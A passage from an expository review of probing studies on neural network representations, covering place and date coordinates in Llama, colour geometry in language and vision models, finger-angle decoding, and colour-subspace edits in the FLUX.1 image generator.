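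The best argument for the word-statistics account is that a high R² here does not require a map. Differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude, and differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in year of death. Assigning each place the average position of its true country gives an R² of 0.96, higher than any of the models. Most of Llama's advantage over word averages comes from choosing the right country or century. Within countries, its predictions correlate at only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. The negative R² for left-out continents, in both language models and static vectors, is also evidence against a map.

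The best case for a map, however, starts with Llama's median error for places, which is less than a third of the article vectors'. Llama achieves this even though the name must first be matched to the right place, while each article vector already belongs to the right place. Leaving out single countries also raised the error much less than random guessing would.

The low correlations within countries may also understate what Llama's hidden states contain. Barenholtz removed everything that a linear map could predict from country membership and fitted a new probe to the rest. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Using this information would have reduced the original probe's error only slightly, because only 3–4% of the variance lies within countries. The new probe's R² over all places was at most 0.01 for the same reason, since a correlation of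 0.55 explains 30% of the variance within countries, or about 1% of the total. Also removing whatever the static vectors could predict lowered the two correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so much of the order within countries could not be linearly predicted from word averages.

The reply weakens the inference from R² to a world model, but it doesn't show that Llama has no value subspace for latitude. Static vectors are learned embeddings too, and word statistics can produce orderly geometry, as Karkada and colleagues showed for the months of the year. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack world models. The largest model in the comparison has 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the largest that Gurnee and Tegmark probed.

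### Colour words

In tests on colour, the true geometry comes from human vision. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. They used 330 colour chips, each named by 51 people, and the chips' coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look. They kept the 18 most common colour terms.

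In the first test, each chip's vector was the average of the vectors of its terms, weighted by how many people had used each one. A linear regression predicted the CIELAB coordinates of left-out chips. It resembled a ridge probe, except that it penalised the absolute size of the weights instead of their square. The researchers subtracted the score on a control with the chips' coordinates shuffled. After this subtraction, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.74–0.78, compared with 0.70–0.72 for static vectors and simple counts of neighbouring words.

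This test is weaker evidence about the models than the scores suggest. All 330 chip vectors are mixtures of the same 18 term vectors, and the terms in a left-out chip also appear in the training chips. If the 18 vectors are linearly independent, as random vectors with hundreds of coordinates would be, a linear readout can give each term any chosen score. With a weak penalty, the regression can then predict a chip's colour from the proportions of people who used each name, regardless of which 18 vectors represent the terms. The shuffled control doesn't detect this, because shuffling also destroys the relation between names and colours. Leaving out whole terms would be a better test, but 18 terms are very few for it.

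The second test avoids this problem by comparing the terms directly. For every pair of terms, Abdou and colleagues calculated the similarity of their vectors and the similarity of their colours, then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities. It was 0.23–0.26 in the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA when the terms appeared in sentences, and 0.23 for static vectors from fastText. These correlations are weak but were statistically significant, and they were no longer significant when the colours were shuffled.

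Results for newer models are similar. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examined six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using colour descriptions in up to ten languages. The models' agreement with CIELAB, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), ranged from 0.0 to 0.2 and fell towards the output layers. CKA compares two sets of pairwise similarities and equals 1 for a perfect match. Linear probes nevertheless classified colours with up to 96.7% accuracy.

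These results are compatible because a small colour component can be easy to decode and still have little effect on pairwise similarities. Many descriptions also name a colour, as in "dark green", which may make classification easy.

### The colour of a grey banana

A probe can also predict a colour that is absent from the input. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) studied canonical colour, the colour an object typically has. They collected up to five images for each of 708 kinds of object, made them greyscale and evened out their brightness, then probed five vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into vectors. The probe was logistic regression with a ridge penalty, so its score is accuracy over ten colours instead of R².

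The researchers left whole kinds of object out of training, so a probe tested on bananas was trained without any. From grey images, it predicted the right colour for 40–44% of the objects, compared with 14% for always answering white, the most common colour. With the original colour images, accuracy was about 76–82%. In a separate check with artificially recoloured objects, converting the images to grey removed nearly all trace of the false colour, but the canonical colour could still be decoded.

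The decoded colour seems to depend on what the object is. Chen and colleagues trained a second probe to identify the object. In the later layers of four of the encoders, the colour probe's output matched the canonical colour of the object this probe predicted about 55–65% of the time, including cases where the predicted object was wrong.

The encoders may have directions for typical colours, so that grey bananas, lemons and daffodils all have a "yellow" component. Alternatively, a banana's vector may lie near those of other fruit, and the probe may have learned which colours are common among fruit. Leaving out one kind of object at a time cannot distinguish these explanations, because the training set still contains objects similar to a banana, just as it still contains the neighbours of a left-out country. Leaving out all fruit would be a harder test.

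### Joint angles in image models

How far a finger bends is a truly continuous value that the image itself determines. Shkolnikov kept the weights of fourteen vision and vision-language models fixed and fitted reduced-rank ridge probes to predict the average bend of each of the five fingers. The probes were fitted on 6,400 photographs of hands and tested on another 1,600. The photographs show only 32 people, and the split apparently allowed the same person to appear in both sets, unlike the split in the test on heads.

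The five best encoders had nearly the same R², between 0.547 and 0.559, but their geometry differed. The CKA between SigLIP 2 and CLIP was only 0.41, although their R² values differed by just 0.008. The probes predict only five targets from 1,024 coordinates, so many different arrangements of the vectors can give equally good linear readouts. Equal R² values are therefore poor evidence that two networks encode a value in the same way.

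The scores for single fingers show how strongly R² depends on the spread of the value. For SigLIP 2, R² was 0.70 for the ring finger and 0.195 for the thumb. But the thumb's angle has a standard deviation of 4.9°, compared with 13–16° for the other fingers. The root-mean-square error was therefore about 4.4° for the thumb and at least 7° for the ring finger, so the probe predicted the thumb's angle more accurately despite its lower R².

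How a researcher prepares the vectors can also lower the score. A vision encoder produces one vector for each patch of the image, and the ridge probes used the average of these vectors. For head pose, replacing the plain average with a learned weighting raised the mean R² of the encoder DINOv2 from 0.532 to 0.892, and its R² for sideways tilt from 0.052 to 0.779. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Shkolnikov used the test set to decide when to stop training. Even so, a gain this large suggests that the patch vectors contained information about the tilt and that plain averaging hid it from the linear probe.

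### Decoding and use

A network uses a decodable value only if its later computations depend on that value. For example, if the colour-mixing transformer uses the red direction, adding 0.4 of red to one input embedding should raise the red in the answer by 0.2. No R² can establish this dependence, because fitting a probe does not change the network's computation.

A model's answers often don't reflect values that a probe can decode. Chen and colleagues showed grey images to three vision-language models and asked for each object's typical colour. PaliGemma answered correctly for 4.1% of the objects, while a probe of its language layers was correct for 43.2%. Molmo's answers and its probe had similar accuracy, at 44.5% and 42.7%, but this doesn't prove that the answers depended on the directions the probe found.

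Shkolnikov found a similar gap for hands. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B was off by 20.0° on average when asked for finger angles in text, with three worked examples, while a probe of its hidden states was off by 7.3°. Training small additions to the model's weights on 2,000 labelled images reduced the error of its text answers to 7.5°. Shkolnikov concludes that the model already encoded the angles but had not learned to express them.

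The comparison makes the original answers look more informative than they were. If the angles are roughly normally distributed, always giving the average angle for each finger would produce an error of about 10°, half the error of the text answers. The model may have been reporting different angles from the ones the question meant, and the extra training would have corrected that too. Because this training changed the model, the result shows that the model can learn to report the angles but doesn't show that it used them before.

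A wrong answer doesn't rule out use either, because the model might need the value for another task. The direct test is to change the value inside the network and check whether the output changes accordingly, as Modell did by steering Llama along its curve for years. Gurnee and Tegmark tried this early on with a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model the title and creator of a song, a film and a book, followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron at different levels. In all three cases, this changed the predicted decade. The result shows that the neuron can influence predicted dates, but three famous works are a small sample, and one neuron is not the whole direction the probe found.

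### Editing colour in FLUX.1

Image generators allow a more thorough test, because anyone can measure the colour in the generated image. FLUX.1 generates an image from a text prompt by starting from random noise and refining a grid of vectors, called latents, in 50 steps. An autoencoder's decoder then turns the latents into pixels.

In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) encoded 400 solid-colour images and averaged each image's latents. The first three principal components accounted for 100% of the variance after rounding. A strongly curved code would have needed more than three dimensions, even though colour has only three degrees of freedom. The 100% is not comparable with the value share of tokens, because solid-colour images have no identity apart from their colour.

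Within the three dimensions, the colours form a double cone. Lightness runs from black to white along the axis, hue is the angle around it, and saturation is the distance from it. A ridge probe for the hue angle would do badly, since hue wraps around (on an ideal circle, R² is 0.61), but probes for its sine and cosine would work. Pach and colleagues instead wrote down a formula that needs only eight reference colours: black, white and six hues. With lightness l between 0 and 1, it gives the saturation as

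saturation = distance from the axis / (R(1 − |2l − 1|))

where R is the radius of the double cone at its widest point for that hue. At l = 0.75 the cone is half as wide, so a colour at a distance of R/4 has a saturation of 0.5.

The formula predicts colours moderately well. On finished pictures of single objects, the average error per pixel was 12 on a standard scale of visible colour difference, where Loyola and colleagues put the smallest noticeable difference at about 2.3. The formula can also predict the final colours while an image is still forming, if corrected for how far the latents have moved from the initial noise. After 10 steps, its error for the average colour of plain walls was 9, compared with 23 for running the decoder early, but the correction came from the same 26 wall images. On pictures of objects, both methods had an error of 13.

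Pach and colleagues edited each image by changing the latents at step 9, only within the three dimensions, and then letting the generation continue. The prompt named an object but no colour. The table compares these edits with leaving the colour unspecified and with naming it in the prompt. The first column of results comes from GenEval, a standard benchmark, and the others from 4,080 images of 20 objects in 51 target colours.

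| Source of the colour | Correct colour name | Hue error | Saturation error | Lightness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 86° | 59% | 21% |
| Prompt | 79% | 30° | 43% | 14% |
| Edit of the object only | 68% | 14° | 37% | 6% |
| Edit of the whole image | 72% | 18° | 33% | 9% |

These edits provide evidence that the three directions control the image's colour, which no R² could show. If the directions were only correlated with colour, as common names might be with redness, moving the latents along them would not have changed it. The colour also changed as predicted, with a hue error of 14°. Random hues would be off by 90° on average, so general damage to the latents cannot explain the result. Such damage is harder to rule out when researchers only remove a subspace and accuracy drops.

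The edits mostly left the rest of the picture in place. After a whole-image edit, the object's outline overlapped with the original by 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.60 when the prompt set the colour. The edits controlled saturation less well, with errors only slightly smaller than those from prompting.

The timing of an edit helps show which part of the system uses the subspace. Edits made after the generator had finished looked like a thin layer of paint on the object. With earlier edits, the generator adapted the rest of the scene. When the researchers recoloured a crystal ball, its reflection on the table and the smoke around it also shifted towards the new colour. This suggests that the generator, and not just the decoder, responds to colour along these directions.

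The latents are the decoder's only source of colour, so it would have been surprising if the decoder did not use the three colour dimensions. A hidden state in a language model may contain many values that later layers don't use, so a successful edit there would be more informative. The edits also don't show that the three dimensions contain all the colour information. Showing that would require removing them and checking that no colour could be recovered from the latents of textured images.

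Pach and colleagues derived their directions from how the latents move as colour changes, so the directions represent the shift A rather than a probe's weights w and are better suited to editing. They found similar colour geometry in the autoencoders of three other image generators, including FLUX.2. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) also edits colours in FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 with a basis of three directions. Its method makes a scene less saturated by multiplying the two CIELAB coordinates other than lightness by the same factor, which leaves hue and lightness unchanged.
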